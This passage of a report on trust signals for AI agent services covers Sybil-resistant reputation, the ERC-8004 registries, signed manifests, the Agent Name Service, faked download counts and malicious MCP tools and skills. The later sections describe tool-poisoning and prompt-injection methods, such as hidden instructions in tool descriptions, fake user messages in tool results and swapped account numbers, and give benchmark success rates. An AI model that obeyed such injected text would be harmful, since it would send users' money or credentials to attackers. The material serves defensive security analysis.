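             + a × (share of starting trust given to j)
```

Suppose *a* is 0.2 and all the starting trust goes to a bank. The bank gives its trust to an accountant, and a dishonest payment service creates a fake account that vouches for the service.

| Situation | Bank | Accountant | Dishonest service | Fake account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
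| Only the fake account rates the service | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0 | 0 |
| The accountant gives the service 10% of its trust, and there is no fake | 0.537 | 0.429 | 0.034 | – |
| The accountant gives the service 10%, and the service and the fake rate each other | 0.472 | 0.377 | 0.084 | 0.067 |

In the first row, the accountant gives all its trust to the bank, so the fake has no trust to pass on, and neither would a thousand fakes. But once the service has earned a little trust from the accountant, it can more than double its score by exchanging ratings with a single fake, because the trust circulates between them instead of returning to the bank.

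The members chosen in advance are essential. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the members are. A plain average of everyone's ratings is one example. An attacker could copy the whole pattern with fake accounts and put one of them in the position of the most trusted member. A symmetric function would give that account the same score as the member it copies.

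Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which asymmetric functions can resist fakes. One function that meets their definition of resistance measures how much trust can flow from the party asking to the party it is asking about. If the importer's trust in its accountant is 10 and the accountant's trust in the dishonest service is 3, the service scores at most 3 for the importer, however many fakes vouch for it.

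However, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that this definition only guarantees that no fake scores higher than the attacker could. A hundred fakes behind the service could each score 3, and if clients give each of them a small job because of that score, the attacker can steal a hundred times. Measuring trust this way also leaves the importer with no score for a good service that none of its contacts, or their contacts, has used.

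### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for publishing agents' identities and reputations on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. It has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file describing it. The reputation registry holds clients' feedback. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it on these blockchains.

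They collected every entry in the other two registries up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
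| Rated agents left with no feedback after removing flagged records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. The 3% to 15% in the second row is based on services that the files declare. The study's abstract describes these agents as having a live service, but the share that works may be smaller. The registries have kept growing since, and Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, put the number of agent identities in blockchain markets at more than 550,000 by October.

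The feedback met none of the four conditions. Each record has a number and a label that the reviewer makes up, and the standard sets no scale for either. On Base, 730 records gave an agent's revenue, with figures up to about 5,000. On Ethereum, some reviewers used the label "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100, so even scores with the same label may not be comparable.

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, which a single record can change a great deal. Suppose a client accepts only services that average at least 90, and a service has one rating of 85. Its operator opens a new account and gives the service 100. The average is now (85 + 100)/2 = 92.5, and the service qualifies. On Base, this would typically cost about a quarter of a cent. For a service with more ratings, the number of perfect scores it needs is:

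```
k = n × (threshold − average) / (100 − threshold), rounded up

1 rating averaging 85:    1 × 5/10 = 0.5, so 1 fake
20 ratings averaging 85:  20 × 5/10 = 10 fakes
```

Ten fakes would still cost only about three cents on Base. Among agents whose ratings appeared to be out of 100, the typical one on each blockchain needed a single perfect score to reach 90, and 68% to 88% needed five or fewer. The calculation assumes the registry caps ratings at 100, which it doesn't. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

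Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of feedback records had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base might have paid without attaching proof, and found that only 6.2% had sent anyone the kind of payment agents there normally use.

Faking a score is also cheap compared with what agents earn. Among agents on Base whose income the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of one fake record. But $0.70 is a tiny sum, and the study did not examine whether anyone lost money by relying on a false score, so it shows that the scores would be easy to exploit but not how much fraud has taken place.

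Among 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between their average scores on the two blockchains was close to zero (0.05). If the scores reflected quality, an agent should score about equally well on both. Different labels and scales may explain some of the mismatch, but a client comparing agents by these averages would also be mixing those labels and scales.

The standard's designers warned against averaging everyone's feedback. The summary function requires the client to name the reviewers it wants to count, and the designers expected that other services would emerge to rate reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist.

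### How far to trust the Sybil flags

ERC-8004's only rule against self-promotion bars an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it. An owner can get around this by opening another account. A new blockchain account needs some currency to pay transaction fees, so Xiong and colleagues looked for such accounts by identifying who first sent money to each reviewer. They then traced the funding back to its original source and flagged reviewers who shared one.

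This method can flag people who have nothing to do with each other. Many people buy cryptocurrency on a large exchange and withdraw it to a new account, so the exchange is the first funder of all those accounts. The study excluded accounts funded by smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but it doesn't mention excluding exchanges. The shares of reviewers it flagged could therefore be well above the true shares of Sybils.

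The method can also miss Sybils. One operator funded 80 accounts on Base through a smart contract, and the flagging rule excludes funding of that kind. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts did nothing after that. An attacker who funded each account from a different source would also escape detection.

The reviewers' behaviour suggests that much of the feedback was coordinated. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of all the feedback there, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70.

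Coordinated feedback isn't necessarily fraudulent. A company that automatically tests agents from several accounts would produce a similar pattern. On Ethereum, the flagged records raised the displayed score by a median of 11 points among agents that also had other feedback. On BNB Smart Chain they lowered it by 9 points, and on Base they made almost no difference. An operator promoting its own agents would be unlikely to lower their scores, so some of this activity may have been testing, attempts to fill the registry with data, or attacks on rivals.

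Only 770 records on Base claimed proof of payment, and flagged reviewers wrote 713 of them. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed payment is no sign of genuine feedback, because nobody verifies the claim. But 669 of the 770 records referred to a real transaction, almost always a payment into the shared holding account of one agent marketplace, so at least 612 had both a flagged reviewer and a reference to a real payment. These reviewers may have been paying themselves or copying other people's references. They may also have been real customers whose accounts the same company had funded, in which case the flags are wrong.

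### Gaming a score with real customers

A service can get a misleading score without any fake accounts, for example by turning down difficult work. Suppose service A accepts every invoice. It gets 99% of ordinary ones right and 70% of unusual ones, such as credit notes, which make up a fifth of its work, for an overall success rate of 93.2%. Service B accepts only ordinary invoices and gets 97% of them right. B has the better score, although A is better at the work they both do and handles work that B refuses. A registry could correct for this by counting refusals, but then honest services would lose points for admitting that a job is beyond them.

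An agent can also earn a good reputation and then exploit it. Sharing reports should discourage this, because one theft can put off every future client, whereas a private record helps only the victim. But the agent can still steal from everyone who hires it before the first complaint arrives, and then register under a new name.

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for debates in which several agents answer the same question and a system combines their answers. The attacks included agents that behaved honestly until they had a good reputation and then gave wrong answers. The defence checks each new answer as well as the agent's past record, and limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model. On maths problems, averaged over all the attacks, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 54% for the best of seven other methods, including EigenTrust. But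 it needs several answers to compare, and the importer hires only one service to pay an invoice, so the assistant can't compare the result with anything until after the money has gone.

Real customers may also be unwilling to report what happened. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback after bad trades, apparently because users feared getting negative feedback in return. They also describe a seller who, after a mix-up, sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked for no negative comment. Agents that both buy and sell services could face the same pressures, since ERC-8004 feedback is public and shows the reviewer's address. Two agents could also praise each other after every job, and both would have real transactions as evidence. Publishing both sides' reviews at the same time would make retaliation harder, but it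 wouldn't stop agents from agreeing to exchange praise.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each feedback record refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify. This would exclude nearly all the feedback now in the registries and make fake reviews more expensive. But an operator can hire its own service through a second account and lose only the fees. The requirement works better if a marketplace takes a substantial commission, which honest customers would then have to pay too. It would also let anyone see which payment service the importer uses and how often.

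Limiting how much each reviewer counts would address cases like the one on Base, where a single account rated the same agent 1,181 times. But posting that many ratings from separate accounts would cost only about $3.20 in typical fees, plus the work of setting up the accounts. Xiong and colleagues therefore suggest applying the limit to each funder or verified identity. If the registry identifies funders the way the study did, all the customers of a large exchange might share one reviewer's limit.

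They also suggest replacing the average with the median, the middle rating, which an attacker can't fully control without supplying about half the ratings. This helps popular services much more than obscure ones, because the median of only two ratings is the same as their average. For ratings of 85 and 100, for example, both are 92.5. Agents with feedback on Ethereum had only two records each on average.

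Keeping a separate score for each type of task would help with services that avoid difficult work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes this for software work, with each score also showing how carefully someone checked the results. In its example, a client who needs a security audit is choosing between two agents. One has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, but only automated scanners have checked its ten security jobs. A newer agent has done 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, as judged by human experts. A single overall score would favour the first agent, while separate scores would favour the second.

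Chishti and colleagues haven't tested their design, and they acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to measure the strength of a check. Agents could also collude with the people who check their work, so they propose assigning checkers at random. Because each separate score rests on fewer ratings, a single fake rating could decide a service's score for credit notes.

The design also requires agents to put down a deposit, which they lose if they perform badly. A new agent could offer a larger deposit to make up for its lack of a record. To deter theft, the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it has to exceed what the operator could steal. If clients can prove half of all thefts, a service that handles one 4,250 zł invoice at a time needs a deposit of more than 8,500 zł. If it holds twenty such invoices at once, it could steal the money for all of them, so it needs a deposit of more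 than 170,000 zł. AgentValve instead limits the possible loss by reserving part of a finite amount of trust for each pending payment.

Large deposits would keep out small, honest services. Friedman and Resnick found the same problem with entry fees, since a fee high enough to deter rich cheats also excludes poor newcomers. They noted that deposits have another drawback because some authority has to decide when a participant forfeits one. For a payment service, that authority would need to see bank records in two countries to tell whether the supplier got its money.

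The importer's assistant could avoid some of these difficulties by counting only feedback from firms it has reason to trust, which the ERC-8004 summary function allows. This would exclude fake reviews, provided the trusted firms report honestly. But fewer than 4,000 accounts had left any feedback on the three blockchains by mid-May, so a firm the importer trusts, such as its accountant, is unlikely to have left any.

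## What verified names, certificates and download counts show

If no firm the importer trusts has rated a payment service, the assistant can still check the service's listing, which may include a verified domain, a link to an audit report, a download count or a "read-only" label. Some of these take effort to fake, but a publisher can add others just by typing a word.

### Checking an ARD trust manifest

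In ARD, the main evidence of who publishes a component is the trust manifest, an optional part of the component's entry. The invoice service's manifest might look like this, with some values shortened:

```json
"trustManifest": {
  "identity": "did:web:faktura.example",
  "attestations": [
    {
      "type": "SOC2-Type2",
      "uri": "…/soc2.pdf",
      "mediaType": "application/pdf",
      "digest": "sha256:9f86d0…"
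    }
  ],
  "signature": "eyJhbGci…"
}
```

The attestation links to a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses a company's security controls. Bu and colleagues leave the details of checking a manifest to *AI Catalog*, the draft standard that ARD builds on.

1. Identity. It compares the domain in the manifest with the one in the entry's identifier, and rejects the manifest if they differ.
2. Signature. It sets the signature aside, puts the remaining fields in a standard order and format, and uses the identity to look up the publisher's public key. If the signature matches, someone with the corresponding private key signed exactly these fields.
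3. Attestations. It downloads the audit report, computes the file's hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) and compares this with the digest. It then has to judge the report itself, including whether it is still current.

The two drafts differ on the first step. ARD v0.5 requires only the domains to match, but *AI Catalog* requires the identifiers to be identical, so a client that followed *AI Catalog* strictly would reject the manifests in ARD's own examples. Those examples also lack signatures and digests, and *AI Catalog* lets clients skip verification. In practice, OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, could install plugins from its marketplace without enforcing the checks meant to reveal altered files, according to GitLab's April 2026 security advisory *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp*.

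A valid signature may add little even when the client checks it. With an identity like the one above, the client fetches the key from the publisher's own website. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* points out that an attacker who can rewrite the catalogue on a site can usually replace a key on the same site, so the forged manifest passes verification. specification.website removed its own signature for this reason. An encrypted web connection already proves that the file came from the domain, so the signature helps only if the key is somewhere the attacker can't reach. For example, the client could have saved the key earlier, or the publisher could put it in a DNS record protected by DNSSEC, a system for signing such records.

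The signature also covers only the manifest, so an attacker could change the service's address elsewhere in the entry and send the importer's invoices to a different server without invalidating the signature. A publisher can reduce this risk by including a hash of the component's definition in the signed manifest. A client that checks the hash would then detect a substituted definition.

Attestations are weaker evidence than they look, because the format has no field for who issued them. In ARD's example, the company hosts its SOC 2 report on its own domain. The digest would show that the file is the one the publisher listed, but the publisher could have written the report itself. A registry asked for services with SOC 2 reports could also match the label without opening the reports. ARD's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* says the protocol's job is "to communicate trust, not to confer it."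 That is more accurate than Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*, which describes the manifest as a way to prove authenticity and meet compliance standards such as HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

### How the Agent Name Service works

The Agent Name Service (ANS) adds an outside party that checks domains and keeps a public record. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose payment agent is told to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's and has a valid web certificate for it. The most common type of certificate proves only that its holder controls the domain, so the payment agent can't tell the attacker's domain from the supplier's.

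The operator of the invoice service applies to a registration authority to register version 1.0.0. The authority checks that the operator controls `faktura.example` by asking it to publish a code there. The operator gets an ordinary web certificate for the domain and a second one from a private issuer for that version of the service. The authority then adds a signed record of the registration to a public log, and the operator publishes DNS records that point to it.

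The log is designed so that nobody can rewrite it without being detected. Its operator hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes pairs of hashes together until a single root hash remains, and signs the root. Changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had saved the earlier root could detect the change. The operator can prove that an entry is in the log by supplying one hash for each level of pairing, which is three hashes for a log of eight entries and about 30 for a billion.

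A client can choose how much of this to check.

| Tier | What the client checks | What an impostor using the real domain would need |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The web certificate | A fraudulent certificate |
| Silver | Also that the certificate matches a signed DNS record | Also control of the domain's DNS |
| Gold | Also the registration in the log | Also a log entry that matches the false certificate, which others can see |

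An attacker who steals the service's private key needs none of these, because the existing certificate and log entry would still match. The tiers describe what a client checked, so a "Gold" badge on a service's website would mean nothing. If the client can't reach the log, the draft lets it fall back to Silver and record the downgrade. An assistant about to send money should probably stop instead, since an attacker may be able to block the connection to the log.

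The attacker in Courtney and colleagues' example could still pass all three tiers. The attacker owns the look-alike domain and can register it with ANS, and none of the checks compares it with the supplier's domain. The draft offers optional remedies, including certificates that name an organisation and Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs), which are standard codes for companies. LEIs are public and anyone can copy one, so an LEI is not evidence of identity unless the registration authority checks it.

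Similarly, ANS can miss software changes. Operators must register every new version, but the authority records a hash of the service's description, not its code, so an operator could switch to a cheaper model without triggering an alarm if it left the description unchanged. Courtney and colleagues list proof of which code is running as future work. They also acknowledge that the log's guarantees fail if the registration authority and the log's operator collude, and one company may run both. Publishing the root hash on an independent ledger would make it harder to backdate or rewrite entries, but the two could still record a false registration.

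The Agent Name Service (ANS) specifications are still drafts. According to the service's own *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, ANS establishes identity, and applications decide what another agent may do.

### Signed agent cards and outside authorities

A2A lets an operator sign its agent card. The signature covers the whole card, including the address that receives tasks, so checking it would reveal a change of address that checking ARD's signature would not. A2A's signature has the same weakness if the key is on the same website as the card.

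ANS defines its own signed card, which can list claims about the service, each with an issuer and an expiry date. In the draft's example, the auditor hosts the SOC 2 report on its own domain. This is much better evidence than a copy on the publisher's site, provided the client recognises the auditor. The same card includes an inventory of the service's software, with "self" as the issuer.

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a central root authority that would approve registries to vouch for agents and could revoke that approval. The lead authors work at China's internet registry. Each agent's name would end in the suffix of the registry that checked it, so a client could see who had vouched for the agent. The root could cut off a registry that kept admitting impostors, but it could also exclude honest registries.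 ANS avoids this concentration of power by letting anyone run a registration authority, but clients must then work out which authorities are careful.

For payments, a financial regulator's licence would be more useful to the importer than any of these certificates, because a licensed firm has legal duties to its customers. The assistant should look the firm up in the regulator's own register and check that the contact details there match the service's domain, since fraudsters often copy the names and licence numbers of real firms.

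### Download counts, stars and badges

In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly showed how easily a publisher could fake popularity on OpenClaw's skill marketplace, now called ClawHub. He published a skill called "What Would Elon Do", which promised to help users make decisions like Elon Musk but contained a harmless backdoor. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, people who used it saw a message saying they had been hacked.

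In The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*, O'Reilly explains that he used automated requests to raise the skill's download count above 4,000. The marketplace didn't limit the requests or check whether they came from the same person. The skill rose to the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries installed it before he ended the experiment.

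OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, quickly began fixing the flaws O'Reilly reported, and OpenClaw later made O'Reilly its lead security adviser. By March, ClawHub limited request rates and counted at most one download per skill per hour from each user or network address. Under that rule, reaching 4,000 downloads from one address would take 167 days, but 100 addresses could do it in 40 hours.

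Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports that the company's researchers found a second way to inflate ClawHub's download counts, which bypassed all the new checks. They published an Outlook skill that secretly sent them each user's name and network domain, and gave it more than 20,000 false downloads. The skill reached first place in its category and ran about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities. ClawHub fixed the flaw within a day of Silverfort's report on 16 March.

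Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for managing email and calendars. The agent picked Silverfort's skill and explained that it had the highest score, which ClawHub calculated partly from downloads. A false count can therefore influence an agent through a search score even if the agent never looks at the count. Silverfort sells security products and reports only one such choice, so the test doesn't show how often inflated counts mislead agents.

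Download counts can mislead even when nobody has faked them. The ClawHub page for Jeff's *Clawhub Skills Stats*, a skill that looks up ClawHub statistics, shows 396 downloads but only one installation. Automated copying and scanning can add downloads without adding users, and some users may have turned off the reporting that ClawHub uses to count installations. OpenClaw drops installations from the current total if they haven't reported for 120 days, so that total is a better measure of present use than downloads. But the reports come from software on users' machines, so an attacker could probably fake them too.

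Even real popularity is poor evidence of security. OpenClaw itself had 83,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, when it was less than three months old. O'Reilly found three critical vulnerabilities in it and its marketplace in one week. Steinberger said it wasn't finished and that most non-technical people shouldn't install it.

A badge's meaning depends on who awards it and for what. The statistics skill has two "Benign" badges, which mean two scanners found nothing harmful in it. Bu and colleagues suggest that a registry could display a "verified" shield next to a publisher's name, but the shield would mean only that the domain matched. The importer might reasonably take either badge as approval of the service.

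### Labels that publishers write themselves

MCP's safety hints are the easiest signals to fake, because a publisher can change one by changing a single word. A publisher can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or limited to a closed set of data. Clients must treat these hints as untrusted when they come from an unknown server.

A warning is more believable than a reassurance, because a dishonest publisher has little reason to label its own tool destructive. A client can ask the owner for approval when a tool carries a warning, but it shouldn't skip approval just because a stranger's tool claims to be read-only. Since most tools in Afsar's sample had no hints, this policy would produce a lot of approval requests. O'Reilly told The Stack that people stop reading such requests by about the tenth and click "Allow".

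An accurate read-only label can also make a tool seem safer than it is. A tool that extracts the amount from an invoice changes nothing on the importer's machine, but its operator may keep a copy of every invoice.

### What a known publisher can still do

A verified identity lets victims know whom to blame, makes it easier to link old complaints to the right publisher, and lets a registry remove everything that publisher has listed. These benefits are stronger when the identity belongs to a registered company rather than just a domain, because a banned publisher can buy a new domain for a few pounds.

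But a malicious publisher can pass every identity check. If Silverfort had published its Outlook skill under its own verified domain, the checks would have succeeded and the skill would have collected the same data. Careless publishers can pass them too, since a certificate doesn't show whether a service's code contains mistakes.

An attacker can also take over an honest publisher's account, and a better record makes the account a more attractive target. O'Reilly told 404 Media that the attacker inherits the downloads, stars and reputation the publisher has built up over years.

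These checks help the importer most when it already knows which company it wants, such as its own bank, and needs to confirm that it has reached the right one. When the assistant has just found a service, a verified company name identifies whom the importer can pursue if the 4,250 zł goes missing. Before paying, the assistant should also consider whether the importer could recover the money from a company in another country.

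## Malicious tools and skills in public marketplaces

Suppose the importer's assistant picks an invoice service from a registry, and the service's publisher is a criminal. The publisher can do harm in several ways, some of which work even if the assistant never uses the service.

### How a chosen component does harm

The simplest attack is ordinary malicious code. An MCP server or a skill's script that runs on the firm's machine usually has the same access to files as the person who started it, so it can copy saved passwords even if the assistant never calls its tools. A hosted service can't read the firm's disk, but it can keep everything the assistant sends it and attack flaws in the firm's software. *MCPSecBench* (2025), a set of attacks for testing MCP products, includes one in which a malicious server runs commands on the user's computer through a vulnerable version of `mcp-remote`,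 a program that connects clients to hosted servers.

An attacker can also keep the malware out of the component and have the installation step fetch it. A skill's instructions might list a helper program as a requirement and give a command for downloading it. Anyone who inspects the skill will find only a command and a web address, and the attacker can change what that address delivers at any time.

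Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the agent in a component's description or output, which requires no malicious code. The publisher may disguise instructions in a tool's output as an error message or a new request from the user.

Poisoned text can also change a single value in an otherwise correct tool call. The importer asks the assistant to pay the Polish supplier, and the assistant calls a payment tool with the right amount but the attacker's account number. The tool itself works as intended. An owner who checks only the tool's name and the amount before approving the payment won't notice the wrong account number.

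Because all the descriptions share one context window, a component can interfere with tools from other publishers. The description of a currency converter could include a false rule about payments, which the assistant follows when it uses the bank's payment tool. The importer could vet the payment tool thoroughly and still lose money because of the converter. A tool can also return a message that it is no longer available and direct the assistant to a malicious replacement.

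### How often poisoned tools work

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested poisoned tool descriptions alongside 353 real tools from 45 MCP servers. In each test, they added a poisoned tool to a server's normal list, gave the model a harmless request and recorded which tools it tried to call and with what values. An attack counted as a success only if the model used a legitimate tool to do the harm, such as reading a private key. Calls to the poisoned tool itself counted as failures, although they could also be dangerous, and made up about 19% of all failures.

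The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The average covers 20 settings from 16 models, since four Qwen3 models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Success rates ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed a value in a legitimate tool call worked best, succeeding 46.7% of the time. Models rarely recognised an attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the hidden instruction and carried on with the task.

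In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten models against 12 kinds of attack, using tools that actually ran. They built 2,000 attack instances from 65 everyday tasks and checked afterwards whether the harm had occurred, for example whether sensitive data had changed. The attacks' average success rate was 40.4%.

The most successful attack in MSB was a tool that requested information it didn't need, which worked 76.5% of the time. In the paper's example, this was the name of the language model, which is much less serious to leak than a password. Instructions hidden in tool descriptions worked 20.2% of the time, and fake user messages hidden in tool results worked 45.7%.

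All the models in both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier. Every test also exposed the model to an attack, so neither average is the probability that an agent using a public registry will be harmed. That probability also depends on how many malicious components the registry contains and how often agents choose them.

### Whether more capable models are easier to fool

Both papers conclude that more capable models tend to be more susceptible because they are better at following instructions, including an attacker's, but the papers' results only partly support this.

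In MCPTox, reasoning made all four Qwen3 models more vulnerable. The attack success rate on the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 23.7% to 58.5%. Model size had no consistent effect. With reasoning on, the rates from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%. Two of the most vulnerable models, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini, were small, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 34.3% was slightly better than average.

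MSB's results for two OpenAI models suggest that an attack's success depends more on the kind of attack than on the model's overall ability. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a tool's description | 2.6 | 48.9 |
| False message from the user in a result | 91.8 | 0.3 |
| False error message in a result | 64.9 | 1.3 |
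| Request for unnecessary information | 95.0 | 98.8 |
| Average of all 12 kinds | 58.6 | 37.2 |

GPT-5 almost never obeyed instructions in tool results, but it was far more likely than the older model to obey instructions in tool descriptions. One likely reason is that the benchmark put the descriptions in the system prompt, where developers give a model its standing instructions. A model that has learned to prioritize the system prompt will treat a stranger's description as if the developer had written it.

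Some weak models also looked safe because they were bad at using tools, so they often failed to make the calls an attacker wanted. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest average attack success rate in MSB, 19.7%, but it completed only 34% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 84% for GPT-5.

In *Subverting Tool Arguments* (November 2026), Dai, Sun and colleagues, the same team that wrote malicious descriptions resembling an honest competitor's, report results for 2026 models. Their attack, GRAFT, changes a tool's description but not its code or parameters, so that agents choose the tool and then put the attacker's value into the call. They compared GRAFT with nine other attacks on tasks from three benchmarks, including MCPTox and MSB. They counted an attack as successful only if its description also got past five detectors.

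The table shows the success rates of six of the attacks on MCPTox tasks, in percent.

| Attack | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | GPT-5.6-Luna (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTH, first version | 40.7 | 39.5 | 43.7 | 4.4 |
| CTH, second version | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 | 8.8 |
| PISmith | 32.0 | 32.0 | 28.0 | 5.9 |
| MCP-ITP | 2.7 | 6.7 | 33.0 | 28.0 |
| AttackMove | 18.7 | 34.7 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
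| GRAFT | 62.7 | 62.2 | 72.0 | 62.7 |

GPT-5.6-Luna resisted the first three attacks much better than the older Llama models. The detectors probably don't explain the difference, since they evaluate a description the same way whichever model will read it. But AttackMove worked three times as often on GPT-5.6-Luna as on the small Llama model, and GRAFT worked equally often on both. CTH relies on explicit commands, which a newer model may have learned to ignore. GRAFT presents the attacker's value as a normal part of using the tool, so there is no obvious command for the model to reject.

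Attack success also depends on the task. On MSB tasks, the three attacks that had rarely succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna worked 69% to 75% of the time, and GRAFT worked every time. Requests in MCPTox usually state the exact value to use, such as a file path, while the requests taken from MSB leave it open. A poisoned description can supply a missing value more easily than it can override one the user wrote, so the importer would be somewhat safer giving the assistant the supplier's account number than telling it to "pay the usual account". The MSB percentages are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the researchers used only 16 of its tasks, so the true rates could be quite different.

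Newer models resist crude attacks better, so on this evidence more capable models are not always easier to fool. But greater capability has not protected them from well-disguised attacks. Neither 2026 model in the table is among the strongest of December 2026. Even four kinds of extra defence together reduced GRAFT's success rate against Qwen3.8-27B on MCPTox tasks only from 88% to 51%.

### The first malicious MCP package

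In September 2025 Koi, a security company, reported what it called the first malicious MCP server in real use. The server, an npm package called `postmark-mcp`, let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery company that had nothing to do with the package. The first fifteen versions worked as described, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address the publisher controlled. Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour.

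The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi, a security vendor, guessed that a fifth of these led to active use, which gave an estimate of 300 affected organisations. The real number could be much lower. The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them, but copies already installed kept forwarding email.

This attack didn't need to deceive a language model. The emails reached the right people, so an agent would have recorded each one as a success, and version 1.0.16 would have passed a probe that checked only for delivery.

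### The ClawHub campaign

In early 2026, Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and classified 341 of them (12%) as malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign. The skills were disguised as useful products, such as cryptocurrency trackers and YouTube tools, and included instructions for users to install another program first. On Macs, this program was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

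Koi's figure counts listings, so it doesn't show how many people followed the instructions. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded by letting users report skills, and ClawHub began hiding any skill that more than three users had reported. This relies on users noticing a problem, which is difficult when the malware runs silently.

Later counts differ partly because ClawHub was growing quickly. By mid-February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among about 10,700, or 8%. The count had more than doubled in about two weeks, although the share had fallen. Antiy, another security company, counted 1,184, but its total covered the marketplace's history, including skills that were no longer available.

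Security companies also define malicious skills differently. Some count only skills that deliberately steal data or install malware, while others include careless ones, such as a skill that exposes a password by mistake. A careless skill can still cost the importer money, but it is poor evidence of a criminal campaign.

### Skills that turned malicious on skills.sh

In August 2026 the security company Zenity reported a campaign on skills.sh, Vercel's public registry of skills. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, attackers copied existing skills and published the copies under similar names. The copies were harmless at first. After they had gained a good number of installs, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect SSH keys (which give access to other computers), cloud passwords and database credentials and send them to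 the attackers.

One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs in total, but Zenity couldn't say how many people the attack had affected. One person can install a skill on several machines, and the total doesn't show how many installs came after the skills turned malicious.

Zenity found dozens of other skills that were malicious or dangerous, and hundreds of empty names that it believed attackers were saving for later. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills it had identified, but users still had to delete the copies on their own machines.

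Testing these copies before installation would have found nothing wrong. Updating promptly may have replaced a harmless version with the malicious one, which users who never updated may have avoided.

Another group of copies was malicious from the start. In late July, a GitHub account published "improved" versions of popular Claude Code skills and plugins. These versions kept the original functions but included a hidden Windows program that installed MopsStealer, which steals passwords. Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* reports that AIR, a security company, found 487 GitHub repositories containing such copies. Some versions ran the program during installation, and another ran it each time the agent called the tool.

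Five of the fakes reached GitHub's list of trending projects with 2,482 stars between them, most of which AIR believes the attacker bought. The account has since disappeared, but 413 copies of its repositories remained online. On 26 November, one of the fakes was still available on skills.sh and had passed three automated security audits.

### A tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace

In the cases described so far, the publisher was dishonest or an impostor. On 29 October 2026, however, developers using Cursor, an AI code editor, received malware through the listing of a real, well-known publisher. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available in its marketplace for about eleven hours. It reached at most 5,000 users.

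The attack began when Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, exposed an access key that Cursor had given it. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the attacker used the key to copy old records of coding sessions, some of which contained credentials. Those credentials gave the attacker access to several of Cursor's internal tools.

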